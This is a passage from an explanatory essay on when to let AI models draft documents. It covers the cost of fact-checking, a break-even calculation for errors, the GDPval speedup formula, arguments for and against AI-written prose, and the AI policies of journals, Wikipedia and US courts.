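The table compares these with two partial checks. The first relies on the editor from the earlier example, who doubts 60% of false claims and 5% of true ones. The second relies on software that we assume flags 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. Every row assumes that looking up a false claim always reveals the error.

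| Way of checking | Claims looked up | Time | False claims left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor looks up doubtful claims, 3 minutes each | 12 | 37 min | 1.6 |
| Editor looks up flagged claims, 3 minutes each | 23 | 1 h 8 min | 0.8 |
| Editor looks up every claim, 3 minutes each | 200 | 10 h | 0 |
| Editor compares every claim with an attached passage, 1 minute each | 200 | 3 h 20 min | 0 |

The zeros are optimistic, because an attached passage may be wrong or may leave out a qualification from the next paragraph. Three minutes is also less than the students took on HalluHard, which was about five minutes per claim.

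More importantly, somebody has to attach the passages. Attaching them cuts checking time by two minutes per claim, so it saves time overall only if the person spends less than that on preparing and approving the evidence table. A person who finds all the passages without help will probably spend more. Staged drafting then takes longer than checking a finished draft, and the reason to use it is to catch omissions and bad sources early. The climate scientists logged about 46.5 hours for 7,900 words, or a little over five hours per 900 words, though that included much of the writing.

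To decide whether saved time is worth the extra errors, Lijo proposes dividing the minutes saved by the number of additional errors let through. The result is the correction time per error at which the two methods break even. In the table, an editor who looks up only doubtful claims saves 563 minutes compared with looking up all 200, and leaves 1.6 more errors. The break-even time is 563/1.6, or about 352 minutes per error. If correcting an error after publication takes less than that, just under six hours, the quick check takes less time overall. With passages attached to every claim, both checks take a third of the time and the break-even time falls to about two hours, so it becomes worthwhile to check more documents in full.

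Headline figures for time saved often leave checking out. OpenAI tested models on professional tasks in *GDPval* (2025), and its announcement described them as roughly 100 times faster than experts. That figure counts only the time the model needs to produce its answer. The paper also gives a formula for the whole job:

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's time, R is the time an expert needs to review the result, H is the time a person needs to do the task, and w is the share of tasks on which reviewers preferred the model's work. By this formula, GPT-5 was only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast as an expert. Lijo calculates that review alone would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times even if reviewers had always preferred the model's work. GPT-5 is now an old model, but a better one can't exceed that limit unless experts review faster or review less.

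People can also be faster because they check less. Lijo cites an experiment that gave consultants a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Those with the model were faster than those without it, but 19 percentage points less likely to get the task right. Access to a model doesn't always save time. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), students with more access spent longer on their essays on average.

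### The case against AI-written prose, and the case for it

Grunewald (2026), in *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything Substantive*, argues that even a carefully edited AI draft is usually a mistake. His first reason is that people find out what they think by writing. They notice where an argument fails when they have to put it into sentences, and they miss that test when they start from a finished draft.

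Grunewald's second reason is that AI prose is often vague or slightly wrong in ways that are hard to see. He asked Claude Fable 5 for a paragraph on the smuggling of AI chips, a subject he knows well. The paragraph gave estimates ranging from tens of thousands of chips a year to more than a hundred thousand. Such estimates do exist, but he considers the low ones almost certainly wrong, so the sentence is misleading. Someone who looked up the estimates would find the sentence accurate, and would notice the problem only if they could judge the estimates themselves. He also thinks it is rude and misleading to present AI prose as one's own, because readers expect the author to have thought about it.

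Grunewald doesn't object to using AI for research, feedback or line edits that a person deliberately accepts. In *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, Mills similarly recommends asking a model for sources and fact-checks, while accepting that most of the sources may be useless and that the model will miss some errors.

The case for full drafts is strongest when the document matters more than the process of writing it. In *Should You Use AI for a Task?*, Schneier (2026) distinguishes "work", where only the result counts, from tasks like going to the gym, where the effort is the point. He considers AI suitable for work if it does the job well and its mistakes are few and correctable. One participant in an online discussion, *How much of a post are you comfortable for AI to write?* (2026), says AI drafts help people who aren't confident in English and free their time for other things.

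Some evidence also suggests that a model's support improves quality. In an experiment reported in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), people who wrote essays with a model's support scored about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Their ideas were also more alike, except among people who used two different models in complementary roles.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they mostly have different documents in mind. Grunewald's argument about thinking is convincing for an analysis, and the experiment on the polluted town supports it when there is enough time. The argument is weak for a routine notice whose content is already settled. His point about subtle errors applies to both kinds of document, but matters less when the person editing the notice knows all the facts in it. Anyone who argues that verified drafts are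 good enough has to count the time spent on verification, which can take up much of the time the draft was expected to save.

### Rules for journals, Wikipedia and courts

Most institutions make a person responsible for the text instead of prescribing an order of work. Since 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has ruled out listing a chatbot as an author. Authors must disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for the accuracy of the result, but they may let a model write a first draft.

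English Wikipedia is much stricter. In November 2025 its editors adopted a guideline against using language models to generate new articles from scratch, and in March 2026 they extended it to generating or rewriting article content. Contributors may still use a model for basic copy-edits of their own writing, so Wikipedia permits a limited form of the arrangement in which the person drafts and the model advises.

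Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who signs a filing to make a reasonable inquiry into its facts and legal arguments, even if a model wrote the text. Some judges have also required lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify that they have checked its output.

A rule doesn't ensure that people follow it. Jayaram and colleagues cite an estimate that 21% of the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, were written entirely by AI, in breach of the conference's policy.

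### Which documents suit which arrangement

| Arrangement | Suitable documents | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full draft, then editing | Routine letters, meeting summaries, notes to start a discussion | The editor knows the facts, or errors cost little |
| Staged drafting | Policy briefs, research reports, reference articles | The choice of sources can change the conclusion |
| Person drafts, model advises | Essays, expert opinions, scientific arguments, student work | The author's own reasoning is what readers or teachers want |
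| Full draft, then software checks | Sales reports, regular statistical bulletins, summaries of experimental data | A program can compare the text with the original data |

How to divide the work depends on how serious an error would be as well as on the type of document. A meeting summary that will serve as evidence in a dispute needs more than a quick edit by someone who was there. A statistical bulletin may include a paragraph on why sales fell. A program can't confirm the reason from the sales data, so a person should write that paragraph or check its evidence separately.

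Writers can also combine arrangements. For a court filing, a lawyer could choose the precedents and write the argument, ask a model to look for weaknesses and missing cases, and use a program to check that every citation exists. The lawyer would still have to read each case to make sure it supports the argument.
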